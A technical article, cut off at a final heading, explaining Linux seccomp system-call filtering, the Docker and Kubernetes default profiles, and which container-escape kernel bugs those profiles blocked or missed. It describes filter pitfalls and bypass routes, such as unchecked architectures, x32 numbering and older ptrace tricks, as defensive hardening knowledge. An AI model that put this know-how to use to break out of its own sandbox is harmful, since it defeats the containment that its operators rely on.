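# Seccomp system call filtering and its record against container escape exploits

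## What a container escape is and how seccomp filters system calls

Seccomp, short for secure computing, is a Linux kernel feature that limits which system calls a process can make. A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, such as opening a file or creating a socket. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs on every system call the process makes, to allow, refuse or report it. Docker attaches a filter to every container it starts unless the operator turns it off, and Kubernetes can do the same.

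A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes that looks like a small computer of its own but shares the host's kernel with every other container on the machine. A virtual machine boots its own kernel, which takes longer and uses more memory. Because containers start quickly and use little memory, even in large numbers, people run web services, build jobs and now code written by AI agents in them. However, one flaw in the shared kernel can expose everything on the host. A container escape happens when code inside a container gains control of the host or of other containers on it.

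The Linux kernel exposes many system calls that an attacker can target. In TOMOYO Linux's *Linux/arch/x86/entry/syscalls/syscall_64.tbl*, a browsable copy of the kernel's own table, the call numbers for 64-bit PCs run up to 462, with gaps, as of Linux 6.12. Canella, Werner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* that system calls have bugs like any other interface, and that some of those bugs let a program raise its privileges. Yet many calls go unused for the whole life of a process, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. Seccomp can refuse the calls a program never needs, which puts the bugs behind them out of reach without disrupting the program.

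### What each layer around a container restricts

Namespaces limit what a process can see and name. A container gets its own process list, filesystem tree, network interfaces and hostname, and code inside it cannot signal host processes because it has no process IDs for them. Some resources have no namespace, such as the kernel's keyring, which Docker's documentation gives as an example, and the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of file contents. All containers on a host share the page cache, and two containers started from the same image read the same cached pages. If a bug lets one container alter a cached page, the other reads the altered contents too, regardless of what is on disk.

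Linux divides the power of root into separate privileges called capabilities. CAP_SYS_TIME lets a process set the system clock, CAP_SYS_MODULE lets it load kernel modules, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN lets it mount filesystems and do many other things. By default, Docker withholds most capabilities from a container, so even a root process inside it cannot mount a disk.

A user namespace makes an ordinary user root inside a private environment, with a full set of capabilities there and none outside. Unprivileged processes have been able to create one since Linux 3.8, according to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*. The new root cannot set the clock, load a module or mount a disk. It can mount several other kinds of filesystem, including overlayfs since Linux 5.11, and if the same call also creates a network namespace, it can administer that namespace's network stack. These privileges reach only the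 namespace's own resources, so they should not hurt anyone outside it as long as the kernel code behind them works as intended. But much of the code was once open only to real root, and a namespace does not contain an attacker who exploits a memory bug in that code.

The Linux Security Module (LSM) framework adds access checks inside the kernel, and AppArmor and SELinux both use it. These checks run after the kernel has identified the file, socket or process a request concerns. An AppArmor profile can therefore forbid writes in one directory and permit them in another.

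Seccomp restricts the system calls themselves and acts before the other layers. *Seccomp-BPF* (rahalkar.dev, 2026) explains that the kernel runs the filter after the program has entered the kernel but before the call reaches its handler, the function that does the work. Capability and LSM checks generally sit inside the handlers or the code they call, so only seccomp keeps the handler from running at all. Datadog Security Labs' *Container Security Fundamentals Part 6* (2023) uses the common description of seccomp as a "last line of defense", which makes sense if it means that seccomp can catch what the other layers would allow, even though its filter runs first.

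Docker's security layers overlap considerably. More than half of the system calls that Docker lists as blocked also need a capability that a default container lacks. A Collabnix lab exercise grants a container every capability and disables AppArmor so that students know a refusal comes from seccomp. The filter matters most for calls that the other layers don't block, such as those that create a user namespace, which needs no capability.

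### Three routes out of a container

One way to escape a container is to exploit a bug in the kernel. Code in the container makes system calls that trigger a flaw in the kernel code that handles them, and gains control over kernel memory or root privileges on the host. Many of these flaws are first known as local privilege escalations, which let an ordinary user become root. The same flaw can allow an escape from a container because the container shares the host's kernel.

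Another way to escape a container is through a bug in the runtime, the software that sets containers up. runc, which Docker and Kubernetes use, typically runs with root privileges on the host while it prepares a container's mounts and open files. If a hostile image can misdirect runc during this setup, runc itself, a trusted process, does the damage, often through ordinary file operations.

Misconfiguration can allow an escape without any bug. An operator might mount the host's root directory into a container, give it access to the socket that controls Docker, or mark it privileged. According to Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, privileged containers always run unconfined, which means with no seccomp filter.

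Seccomp mainly addresses kernel bugs. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes its threat model as untrusted programs on a trusted kernel, with the filter restricting how the programs interact with that kernel. A runtime that an attacker has misdirected falls outside this model. So does a host directory that the operator mounted on purpose, since almost every program has to read and write files and a filter that blocked this would break the container. The kernel's developers write in their documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox," and offer it as a tool for people who build one.

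### How the kernel runs a filter

Andrea Arcangeli added seccomp to Linux 2.6.12 in 2005, hoping for a market in which people could sell spare processor time and run strangers' code safely. In that first version, now called strict mode, a process could make only four system calls: read, write, exit, and the call that returns from a signal handler. The kernel killed any process that made another call. The market never developed, and four calls are too few for nearly any real program. Linux 3.5 included Will Drewry's patches, which the kernel commit log dates to April 2012, and these let a process supply its own rules. The rules are programs in the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) language, which had long been used to filter network packets.

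To make a system call on x86-64, the 64-bit PC architecture, a program puts the call's number in the register rax and up to six arguments in other registers, then executes the syscall instruction. The kernel fills a read-only 64-byte record with the call number, a code for the architecture whose calling convention the program used, the address of the instruction that made the call, and six 64-bit argument values. The BPF program can read only that record. It loads four bytes at a time, compares or masks them, jumps forward and eventually returns. It keeps no data between calls, so it cannot count them or permit a call just once. It can hold at most 4,096 instructions.

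The filter returns a 32-bit number with an action in the upper half and extra data, such as an error number, in the lower. Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* lists the actions in the following order, strictest first.

| Action | What the kernel does | Does the call run? |
|---|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process | No |
| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call | No |
| Trap | Sends the thread a signal that the program can handle | No |
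| Errno | Returns an error number that the filter supplies | No |
| User notification | Passes the call to a supervisor process and waits | If the supervisor lets it continue |
| Trace | Passes the call to an attached tracer, such as a debugger | If the tracer lets it continue |
| Log | Writes a log entry | Yes |
| Allow | Nothing further | Yes |

A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them on every system call, newest first, and applies the strictest action that any of them returns, so adding a filter can only tighten the rules. Child processes inherit their parent's filters, and a process keeps its filters when it starts a new program with execve. Nobody can remove a filter before the process exits. Otherwise, hostile code could get rid of a filter by starting a new program.

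A process can install a filter only if it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN in its user namespace or has set the no_new_privs flag on itself. Once the flag is set, no program that the process starts can gain privileges, for instance through the set-user-ID bit that makes sudo run as root. This rule protects privileged programs from malicious filters. Without it, an ordinary user could install a filter that made setuid, the call for changing user identity, return success without running. A privileged program started under that filter would keep running as root after its attempt to drop root appeared to succeed.

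Because of this rule, if the operator has not asked for no_new_privs, runc must install the filter while it still holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN, as Jia and colleagues show from its source code. It then drops its capabilities and starts the container's program with the filter already active, so the filter must allow the system calls these steps use, including capset and execve. The filter cannot record that startup is over, so it keeps allowing these calls for as long as the container runs.

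### One refused call, with numbers

Take a program in a container that tries to create a user namespace. The call is unshare, number 272 on x86-64. Its one argument is a set of flags, and the flag for a new user namespace is 0x10000000, as Android's copy of the kernel header gives it. The kernel fills the record like this:

| Field | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | 4 bytes | 272 |
| Architecture | 4 bytes | 0xC000003E, the code for x86-64 |
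| Instruction pointer | 8 bytes | Address of the syscall instruction |
| First argument | 8 bytes | 0x10000000 |
| Other five arguments | 40 bytes | Whatever the registers held |

An argument filter, a rule that also tests a call's integer arguments, could handle the request in a few steps. It loads the architecture and kills the process if the value is not 0xC000003E. It then loads the call number, finds 272, and checks the flags in the lower half of the first argument. Masking them with 0x10000000 gives a nonzero result, so the filter returns 0x00050001. In an older Linux kernel header, 0x00050000 is the code for returning an error, and the final 1 is the error number, EPERM. If the flag were absent, the filter would return 0x7fff0000, the code for allow.

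Docker's default profile, the set of rules it applies when the operator chooses none, is an allowlist. Under the rules in Docker's *profiles/seccomp/default.json*, any unlisted call fails with error 1, "Operation not permitted", and its handler does not run. For an ordinary container, unshare is not on the list, so the filter blocks it regardless of its flags. Datadog Security Labs tried the unshare command in an Ubuntu 22.04 container and got that message under Docker's defaults. When they started the container unconfined, the command succeeded.

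### Why the architecture comes first

A filter needs to check the architecture as well as the system call number, because the same number can refer to different calls. A 64-bit PC kernel normally runs 32-bit programs too, and a process can switch between the two calling conventions. For 64-bit programs, unshare is number 272. For 32-bit programs it is 310, according to the Linux kernel patch that assigned the number. In the 64-bit table, 310 is process_vm_readv, which reads another process's memory. If a filter ignored the architecture, blocking 272 would not stop a 32-bit unshare, and allowing 310 so that a debugger could work would allow a 32-bit unshare too. The Linux kernel documentation describes failing to check the architecture as the biggest pitfall in writing filters. Strict mode had a similar hole until Roland McGrath fixed it in March 2009.

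Checking the architecture field does not distinguish x86-64 calls from those made through x32, a less common convention with the same architecture code. The call numbers differ only in one high bit, which turns 272 into 1,073,742,096. A list of forbidden numbers therefore fails to block x32 calls unless it includes the x32 versions, whereas an allowlist refuses any number not on it. The Linux man-pages recommend allowlists partly for this sort of reason.

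A filter can also miss a forbidden argument. When a system call takes a 32-bit integer, the kernel ignores the upper half of the 64-bit register, but the record that the filter checks contains all 64 bits. If a rule blocks a value by comparing all 64 bits, it will miss that value when any of the upper 32 bits is set.

### Why the filter cannot follow a pointer

Programs open most files through the system call openat. Its second argument is the memory address where the text of the path begins, and its third holds flags that separate reading from writing. A seccomp filter can test the flags, but testing the address is useless because the filter cannot read the text stored there. It therefore cannot distinguish the host's password file from a scratch file. A rule such as "anything except this directory" needs a Linux Security Module (LSM).

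Seccomp deliberately prevents filters from reading the path. If a filter could read it, a program with two threads could evade the check. One thread would call openat with a harmless path, which the filter would approve. Before the kernel copied the path for its own use, the other thread would replace it with the name of a protected file, and the kernel would open a file that no rule had checked. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, a common flaw in earlier systems that handed each call to a separate checking process. Seccomp avoids it by testing only values that arrive in registers, which another thread cannot overwrite. Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list in *Re: seccomp feature development* (2020) that following pointers safely would also mean rebuilding how the kernel copies data from programs across all its calls.

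The limit has become a bigger problem over time because newer calls pack their arguments into structures in memory. Clone3, a newer version of the call that creates processes and threads, packs the flags that create new namespaces this way. (The old 32-bit call socketcall hides the socket's type similarly.) When the standard C library began to use clone3 in 2021, Docker's filter returned EPERM, which the library treated as fatal, and programs could no longer start threads. Berrangé (2021), in *seccomp: add support for "clone3" syscall in default policy*, changed the result to error 38, "no such call". On that error the library falls back to the older clone, whose flags a filter can test.

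User notification partly works around this limit by letting a supervisor process read the path from the caller's memory. If the supervisor then tells the kernel to continue the call, the kernel reads the path again, which reintroduces the race. The kernel also lets the supervisor avoid the race by copying the path, opening the file on the caller's behalf and passing back the open file, but every such call requires switching to another process. Jia and colleagues judge the mechanism inadequate for complex policies because of both the race and the overhead.

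Kernel developers have continued trying to improve seccomp filtering. Sarai (2024), in *seccomp filtering for struct pointers*, proposed an extension for calls like clone3 and openat2. A May 2026 patch series, archived on Patchew as *SECCOMP_IOCTL_NOTIF_INJECT for race-free unotify*, would prevent races when a supervisor handles system calls. The supervisor would give the kernel the data for an openat, bind or write, and the kernel would copy it once and use only its own copy.

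## The default profiles of Docker and Kubernetes

Docker filters the system calls of every container unless the operator chooses otherwise. Kubernetes filters those of a pod, the group of one or more containers that it starts together on one machine, only if the pod's author or the cluster's administrator has asked for a profile. The same image can therefore run with Docker's filter on a developer's laptop and with no filter in production.

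### What Docker's profile refuses

Docker says that its default profile disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls, and describes the profile as "moderately protective". The figure of 44 is only a rough guide, because Docker's table of refused calls has more than 50 rows and leaves some calls out. The profile is an allowlist, so it also refuses any call that kernel developers add later until Docker lists it. A 2024 copy of the profile allows about 350 system call names without conditions, but many of these are 32-bit versions of other calls on the list, such as stat64 for stat.

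Docker gives a reason for each refusal, and most of them fit into a few groups.

| Reason for refusing | Examples | What the calls do |
|---|---|---|
| The resource has no namespace | add_key, keyctl, request_key, clock_settime | Use the kernel's keyring, set the clock |
| The kernel already demands a capability | mount, init_module, reboot, swapon | Mount filesystems, load modules, restart the machine, add swap space |
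| The call is obsolete | create_module, nfsservctl, sysfs, ustat | Serve old programs, if anything |
| The call has led to escapes | open_by_handle_at, the three io_uring calls | Open a file without its path, queue input and output |
| The call could leak information about the host | perf_event_open, lookup_dcookie | Trace and profile programs |

The groups overlap. For example, setting the clock requires both CAP_SYS_TIME and a system call that the profile blocks. Blocking a call that already requires a capability helps if a process gets into a new user namespace and gains capabilities there. Docker lists no capability requirement that would stop a default container from using the keyring calls or userfaultfd (which lets a program handle its own page faults), or from creating a user namespace.

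Docker's table is also out of date. It lists clock_adjtime as blocked, but the 2024 profile allows it. This does little harm because the kernel still requires CAP_SYS_TIME to change the clock. The table also lists socketcall, the old 32-bit call for network operations, which Docker blocked for only five days in May 2026, and ptrace, process_vm_readv and process_vm_writev, which the profile allows on kernel 4.8 and later. The profile for the Docker version in use is a better guide than the table to whether a particular call is allowed.

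Several rows in the table describe filters on a call's arguments. The profile allows personality, which changes how the kernel treats a program, with only five argument values. Docker considers the call poorly tested rather than inherently dangerous. The profile allows socket for most address families but refuses AF_VSOCK, which connects virtual machines with their host. Since May 2026 it has also refused AF_ALG, which reaches the kernel's cryptography code. Docker (2026) added obsolete socket families to the blocked list in version 29.10.0, released on 16 November.

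### How the rules adapt to the container and the host

Docker stores the profile as a JSON file. This shortened excerpt shows the default action and two rules:

```json
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "defaultErrnoRet": 1,
  "syscalls": [
    {
      "names": ["ptrace"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "includes": { "minKernel": "4.8" }
    },
    {
      "names": ["clone3"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
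      "errnoRet": 38,
      "excludes": { "caps": ["CAP_SYS_ADMIN"] }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first two lines make the filter refuse any unlisted call with error 1, EPERM. Docker adds a rule with an "includes" condition only if the condition holds, and leaves out a rule with an "excludes" condition if it holds. Docker checks these conditions when it prepares the container, because the filter cannot look up a process's capabilities. The filter does not change after that, so a process that becomes root in a new user namespace does not gain the calls that Docker reserves for containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

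Docker's default profile allows ptrace, the call that debuggers use to inspect and control another process, only on Linux 4.8 and later. On earlier kernels, a tracing process could change a system call after the filter had approved it, and the kernel did not check the call again. A container with ptrace could use this to get around its own filter. Where Docker allows ptrace, the kernel's ordinary permission checks still limit which processes a debugger can attach to.

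According to the documentation of Docker's seccomp package, the version test compares only the first two numbers of the kernel version and ignores minor revisions and distributors' suffixes. If a distributor copies the ptrace fix into its 4.4 kernel, Docker still treats that kernel as 4.4 and blocks ptrace. A separate rule allows ptrace in any container with CAP_SYS_PTRACE, whatever the kernel version. An operator who grants that capability on an old kernel to get a debugger working therefore reopens the bypass.

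Other capabilities unlock calls in the same way. In the 2024 copy of Docker's profile, CAP_SYS_ADMIN unlocks 23 calls, including mount, setns, bpf and unshare, and removes the restriction on clone's flags. An operator who grants it to make one mount work therefore loosens both the capability limits and the seccomp filter. Narrower capabilities unlock fewer calls: CAP_BPF adds bpf, CAP_PERFMON adds perf_event_open, and CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH adds open_by_handle_at, which Docker blames for an old container escape. The profile has no such rule for the keyring calls, kexec_load, swapon or pivot_root, so they stay blocked even if the operator grants every capability individually.

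The rules list system calls by name, and the software that builds the filter converts the names to the right numbers for each architecture. On a 64-bit PC, the profile covers the 32-bit and x32 calling conventions as well as the normal one. It includes a few calls only for certain processors, such as riscv_flush_icache for RISC-V. On IBM's s390 machines, the profile checks the second argument of clone instead of the first because the arguments are in a different order.

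### The clone3 problem

Programs need clone to create processes and threads, so Docker cannot block it outright. Instead, the profile masks the call's flags with 2,114,060,288 (0x7E020000 in hexadecimal), which combines seven flags for creating namespaces. The call is allowed if the result is zero, as it is for an ordinary new thread. A request for a new user namespace, with the flag 0x10000000, gives a nonzero result and fails with EPERM.

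Docker's filter can check the flags passed to clone but not those passed to clone3, and allowing clone3 outright would let any container create a user namespace. Berrangé therefore changed the error returned for clone3 from EPERM to ENOSYS (error 38), which makes the C library fall back to clone.

The runtime runc already had a safeguard for new system calls, described in GitHub's *[20.10 backport] seccomp*, the pull request that brought the fix to Docker 20.10. If a call's number was higher than every number in the profile, runc treated the call as newer than the profile and returned ENOSYS. The safeguard didn't catch clone3, so the profile must already have named a call with a higher number. Docker had updated its list for some newer calls but omitted clone3, and runc treated the omission as a deliberate refusal.

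The fix reached users in Docker 20.10.10. Until they upgraded, images with version 2.34 of the C library failed on their hosts because of a single wrong error number. Commit messages from affected projects, linked under the pull request on GitHub, mention running the container unconfined or privileged as workarounds, both of which remove every seccomp restriction. One message recommends upgrading Docker instead.

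The error number also caused a problem on MIPS processors, where ENOSYS is 89. Docker's built-in profile returns the right number because it takes the value from the system's own definitions, but a JSON copy with 38 written into it returns the wrong one on MIPS. Sebastiaan van Stijn, a Docker maintainer, proposed separate rules for the two cases.

### A profile that changes between releases

Docker revises its default profile, so the profile can differ between hosts. An older revision of Docker's source code, which Google mirrors, allows io_uring, an interface for fast input and output. The 2024 copy removes io_uring and adds six calls that any container may use: cachestat, fchmodat2, map_shadow_stack and three newer forms of futex, which threads use to wait for each other. Upgrading Docker can therefore break a program that relies on a removed call or fix one that needs an added call.

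Operators can supply their own profile for one container with the --security-opt flag, or for the whole host in the daemon's settings file. Docker recommends against changing the default. Upgrading Docker does not update a custom profile, so a host that still uses one copied from the default before May 2026 lacks the AF_ALG rule.

### What a Kubernetes pod can request

Kubernetes does not ship a seccomp profile of its own for pods. It passes the pod's request to the container runtime, usually containerd or CRI-O, which builds the filter. As Kubernetes (2021) explains, version 1.19 introduced dedicated seccomp fields with three possible values:

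- Unconfined turns filtering off.
- RuntimeDefault applies the runtime's default profile.
- Localhost applies a JSON file that the administrator has placed on the node, the machine where the pod runs.

Users can set a seccomp profile for a whole pod or for a single container. The container's profile takes precedence, and a container without one inherits the pod's. In an example from Kubernetes, the pod is unconfined but its init container uses RuntimeDefault. A reviewer who read only the pod-level setting would wrongly conclude that the init container was unconfined too.

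With Localhost, the profile file must be on every node that might run the pod. Kubernetes does not distribute these files, so developers and administrators have to keep them up to date on each node as the application changes. If the runtime cannot find the file, the container does not start, which is safer than starting without a filter. The flaw CVE-2023-2431 was an exception, because a Localhost setting with an empty file name left the pod unconfined.

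None of these settings can give a privileged container a filter, even if its author requests RuntimeDefault.

### Why a plain pod is still unconfined

In 2021 Kubernetes developers set out to change the default. Their design document, *KEP-2413* (2021), describes SeccompDefault, an option for the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each node. With the option on, a pod without a seccomp setting gets RuntimeDefault. The option went through the project's usual stages, in which a feature gate controls whether an administrator can use a feature.

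| Kubernetes version | Stage | Feature gate | Kubelet option | Pod with no seccomp setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | Alpha | Off | Off | Unconfined |
| 1.25 | Beta | On | Off | Unconfined |
| 1.27 | Stable | Locked on | Off | Unconfined |

A plain Kubernetes pod normally runs unconfined unless an administrator has enabled the option that makes RuntimeDefault the default on its node. The documentation for version 1.36, last edited in April 2026, still instructs administrators to enable this option on each node. According to the design document, enabling the feature gate does not change the default behavior. Some guides wrongly say that RuntimeDefault now applies everywhere, probably because they misread "stable", which here means that the option is finished and available.

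The container runtime can apply a seccomp filter to a plain pod even when the kubelet option is off. Containerd has a setting that gives a chosen profile to containers that arrive without one, and CRI-O has a setting that gives them its default profile. The pod's manifest, the file that describes it, doesn't show whether this has happened. Administrators can check by running crictl inspect on the node, which prints the configuration that the runtime received, including any seccomp rules.

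Managed services, in which a cloud provider runs much of the cluster, do not necessarily turn the option on. In its security checks for Google Kubernetes Engine, Trend Micro describes seccomp as unconfined by default "for historical reasons" and recommends that customers set RuntimeDefault in their own pod definitions. This is sensible on any provider's service, since a setting in the pod definition doesn't depend on how the provider has configured the nodes.

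### The risk of turning it on

Kubernetes left the option off because some existing workloads may need system calls that the default profile blocks. The design document describes two kinds of failure. A program may exit with a "permission denied" error, which is fairly easy to notice, or it may keep running with one feature broken, in which case the cause can take much longer to find.

To find such problems in advance, the developers suggest running the application's tests under a copy of the default profile that records forbidden calls in the kernel's audit log instead of blocking them. Tests can miss calls that a program rarely makes, so the developers also advise enabling the option one node at a time and watching the logs.

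If a workload fails, the administrator can write a custom profile for it, mark it Unconfined, or turn the option off for the whole node. The design document recommends the custom profile. Marking one pod Unconfined leaves the filters on other pods in place, whereas turning off the option removes the filter from every pod on the node that relied on it. The administrator then has to restart the affected workloads, because a running process keeps the filter it started with.

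### What the Pod Security Standards require

An administrator can also reject pods that lack a suitable seccomp setting. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* define three policies, called Privileged, Baseline and Restricted. Privileged imposes no rules. Baseline rejects a pod that explicitly sets its seccomp profile to Unconfined but accepts one that has no seccomp setting.

On a node with the kubelet option off, Baseline makes little difference to filtering, because an author who cannot write "Unconfined" gets the same result by leaving the field empty. Once the administrator turns the option on, the ban on "Unconfined" stops authors from opting out. Baseline also bans privileged containers, which would otherwise run unfiltered.

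Restricted requires RuntimeDefault or Localhost and rejects a pod that leaves the setting out. The setting can go on the pod as a whole or on every container. This gives a Linux pod a profile regardless of the kubelet option, but it does not guarantee a strict one, because the policy checks the type of profile and not the rules inside it. The Kubernetes tutorial includes a one-line Localhost profile that logs every system call and blocks none, and a pod that used it would satisfy the seccomp requirement.

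Unlike with seccomp, Kubernetes applies the runtime's default AppArmor profile to a pod with no AppArmor setting if the host supports AppArmor. On such a host, AppArmor can therefore check the file and socket access of a pod with neither setting, while seccomp blocks none of its system calls.

### Differences between runtimes

The Kubernetes project warns that the RuntimeDefault profile may differ between containerd and CRI-O, and from one release to the next. The developers of SeccompDefault considered a common profile, KubernetesDefault, which the project would have maintained. This would have made the rules more uniform and let the project change them without waiting for each runtime. The developers preferred RuntimeDefault because the runtimes already supported it, and the project would not have to ship another file or match its version to theirs.

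Docker lets administrators replace the default profile for a whole host. CRI-O lets them redefine what RuntimeDefault means, so the same manifest can result in different seccomp rules on two clusters. Containerd always uses its built-in profile for RuntimeDefault, so administrators who want other rules have to use a Localhost profile.

Containerd's profile is Go code that builds the rules for each container, whereas Docker also publishes its rules as a JSON file with conditions. The copy of containerd's code that Google hosts for its container operating system includes LoongArch, a Chinese processor architecture that is missing from the 2024 copy of Docker's profile. For the bugs in the following sections, these differences in architecture matter less than whether a runtime blocks a particular system call yet. A new rule in Docker does not protect a Kubernetes node that runs containerd until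 containerd's developers add the rule too and the administrator installs their release.

Filtering takes some time because the runtime must install the filter and the kernel must run it on every system call. The Kubernetes developers describe the kernel's share of this overhead as "very low" but give no figure. They planned to document that protections against Spectre, a family of processor flaws, could slow filtered programs on certain kernel versions. Their suggested remedies included updating the kernel and runc, or turning those protections off, which would weaken the defense against Spectre.

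## CVE-2022-0185, CIFSwitch and Fragnesia: bugs behind calls the default profile denies

Docker's default profile stops containers from creating user namespaces, which has prevented them from reaching a long series of kernel bugs. Only a process with certain capabilities can reach the buggy code, and a new user namespace would supply those capabilities.

### CVE-2022-0185 and the capability a process can give itself

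CVE-2022-0185 was a bug in the kernel code that prepares a filesystem for mounting. Programs pass mount options to this code through the fsconfig system call, and from Linux 5.1 onward an overlong option could make the kernel write past the end of a buffer. According to CrowdStrike's *CVE-2022-0185* (2022), an attacker could use that write to become root on the host, regardless of the process's namespaces. Researchers found the bug on 18 January 2022 and published exploit code a week later.

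This use of fsconfig requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which ordinary containers do not have. However, the kernel accepts the capability even if the process holds it only in its own user namespace. Withholding CAP_SYS_ADMIN from a container therefore achieves little if the container can still call unshare to create such a namespace.

CrowdStrike showed the effect of seccomp on Kubernetes with two pods made from the same image. The pod with no seccomp setting ran unconfined. It started with 14 capabilities, which did not include CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but after one unshare command its shell had every capability in a new user namespace. In the pod with RuntimeDefault, the same command failed with "Operation not permitted".

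This demonstration covers only the privilege the exploit needs, not the exploit itself. CrowdStrike's *DirtyCred* reports that attempts to exploit a related bug, CVE-2021-4154, failed under Docker's default profile. That bug needs both unshare and fsconfig, which the profile blocks. An attacker using CVE-2022-0185 from a default Docker container would be refused the same two calls. If an operator grants the container CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the profile allows both calls, and the attacker no longer needs a user namespace.

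Aqua Security's *CVE-2022-0185 Linux kernel container escape in Kubernetes* recommended a filter that blocks unshare wherever administrators could not install the patched kernel quickly, and noted that Docker users should already have one. Kubernetes users mostly did not, since few administrators would have turned on the kubelet option that applies a filter to pods that don't specify one while it was still in alpha.

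Administrators can also use a single kernel setting to stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces anywhere on a host. CrowdStrike recommends this for machines that do not run containers. The setting protects processes that no seccomp filter covers, but it breaks programs that build sandboxes out of user namespaces, including some tools that AI coding agents use.

### CVE-2022-0492, which any of three layers stops

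Seccomp deserves less credit for stopping CVE-2022-0492, which became public in February 2022. The bug was in control groups, or cgroups, which Linux uses to limit the memory, processor time and other resources of a set of processes. In the older version of cgroups, an administrator can name a program for the kernel to run when a process in the group ends. The kernel runs that program as root on the host, with every capability. Unit 42's *New Linux Vulnerability CVE-2022-0492 Affecting Cgroups* (2022) traces the bug to the kernel's failure to check that whoever named the program had the CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability.

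A container cannot change the setting directly because it sees the cgroup files as read-only. It first has to mount a writable copy, which requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and it needs a new user namespace to get that capability. Docker's seccomp filter blocks the call that creates the namespace, and the usual AppArmor and SELinux container policies block the mount. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, concluded that any one of the three was enough to prevent the escape.

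An escape therefore required a container with none of them, on a host that let ordinary users create user namespaces. The container also had to run as root or without the no_new_privs flag, and it had to belong to the top-level group for at least one kind of resource. Unit 42's Docker container met this last condition because, although it was in a subgroup for memory, it was in the top-level group for RDMA, a way for machines to read each other's memory directly.

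A plain Kubernetes pod on a host with AppArmor was safe from CVE-2022-0492 even without a seccomp filter, because Kubernetes applies the runtime's AppArmor profile by default. If the bug counts as a success for seccomp, it also counts as one for AppArmor and SELinux. Unit 42 called it the third kernel bug in recent months that let containers escape, and said that seccomp together with either AppArmor or SELinux had been enough to stop all three.

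### The keyring calls and Docker's own list

Seccomp's clearest successes involve the keyring, where the kernel stores passwords and encryption keys for programs. CVE-2016-0728 was a use-after-free bug, in which the kernel kept using memory it had already released. An ordinary user could trigger it through keyctl, the call that manages keys, and become root. The exploit needed no capability or user namespace, so dropping capabilities from the container would not have helped.

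Docker lists this bug among the vulnerabilities it says never affected its containers, because the default profile blocks keyctl. The same rule covers CVE-2014-9529, a keyctl bug that could crash the kernel or corrupt its memory. Docker says it blocks keyctl because the keyring has no namespace, so it did not choose the rule with either bug in mind. Few containerized programs need the keyring calls, and blocking them also stopped containers from using them to trigger bugs in the code behind them.

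Another group on the list contains more than a dozen bugs from 2013 to 2016 that depend on user namespaces. Docker attributes them to the kernel code that user namespaces opened to ordinary users. One of these bugs, CVE-2016-3134, also appears in a separate entry, where Docker credits the lack of CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability for administering a network, with blocking it. Both explanations are right, but the first matters more because a process that could create a user namespace would have had CAP_NET_ADMIN inside it.

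Docker is an interested party, so its list should be read with caution. Docker describes it as a sample of bugs that its developers happened to notice, so nobody can use it to estimate how often the defaults work. Docker also suggests, without evidence, that the defaults probably stop unknown bugs just as well as known ones. Some entries are out of date. The page credits seccomp with blocking ptrace, which the profile now allows on kernels 4.8 and later, and credits the no_new_privs flag, which a container gets only if the operator asks for it.

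Docker's page also lists the profile's failures. The profile did not block modify_ldt, an obscure call that alters a process's memory segments, so attackers could use it to reach two bugs in the kernel's interrupt handling. It also did not fully stop Dirty COW, a 2016 race condition in the kernel's memory management that let users write to memory they were only allowed to read.

### The 2026 bugs and the calls they need

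In the first half of 2026, researchers disclosed several kernel bugs that Docker's existing rules should have covered. The table lists the denied system call each one depends on, and whether anyone has published a test of the exploit under a default profile.

| Bug | Refused call it needs | Known test under a default profile |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23111, in nf_tables | unshare or clone, to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN | None |
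| CVE-2026-43284, the ESP half of Dirty Frag | unshare or clone, to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN | None that names the profile |
| CVE-2026-43500, the RxRPC half of Dirty Frag | add_key | None |
| CVE-2026-46300, Fragnesia | unshare or clone, to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN | One, with SELinux active too |
| CVE-2026-46243, CIFSwitch | request_key, and unshare or clone | None |

The claim that seccomp stops these bugs therefore rests mostly on the profile's rules and on vendors' statements. The rules are fairly strong evidence when a bug cannot be exploited without a call they deny, but weaker if an attacker could reach the same flaw another way. A published test would help to check for other routes.

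### CVE-2026-23111 and Google's bulletins

The kernel's nf_tables subsystem filters network packets, and a process needs CAP_NET_ADMIN to change its rules. In April 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported that CVE-2026-23111 affected Standard clusters on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), where customers manage the nodes. Autopilot clusters, where Google manages the nodes and applies a seccomp filter to pods by default, were safe unless a customer had set a pod to Unconfined or granted it CAP_NET_ADMIN. Both exceptions are consistent with the idea that the filter protected pods by stopping them from creating a user namespace.

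Google published twelve GKE bulletins about Linux kernel flaws between 9 February and 1 May 2026. In ten of them it used the same wording, describing default Autopilot clusters as unaffected, with the same two exceptions. The other two flaws affected Autopilot as well. These are Google's statements, not test results, but Google has good reason to be careful, since a wrong statement would leave its customers exposed.

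Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* helps explain why the exceptions recur. Edera, which sells stronger isolation for containers, counted about 40 kernel bugs from 2020 to 2025 that attackers needed a user namespace to exploit or could exploit much more easily with one. Eighteen were in nf_tables or the surrounding packet-filtering code. Edera also probed 40 kernel operations from an unprivileged container on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The container could reach 8 of them without a user namespace and 27 with one.

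Edera presents this as an argument against relying on user namespaces to separate customers, but it also supports the seccomp rule. Most of the additional operations are available only to a process that has created a user namespace, and a default filter prevents that. The container in Edera's test created one, so it can't have been running under a profile like Docker's.

### The two halves of Dirty Frag

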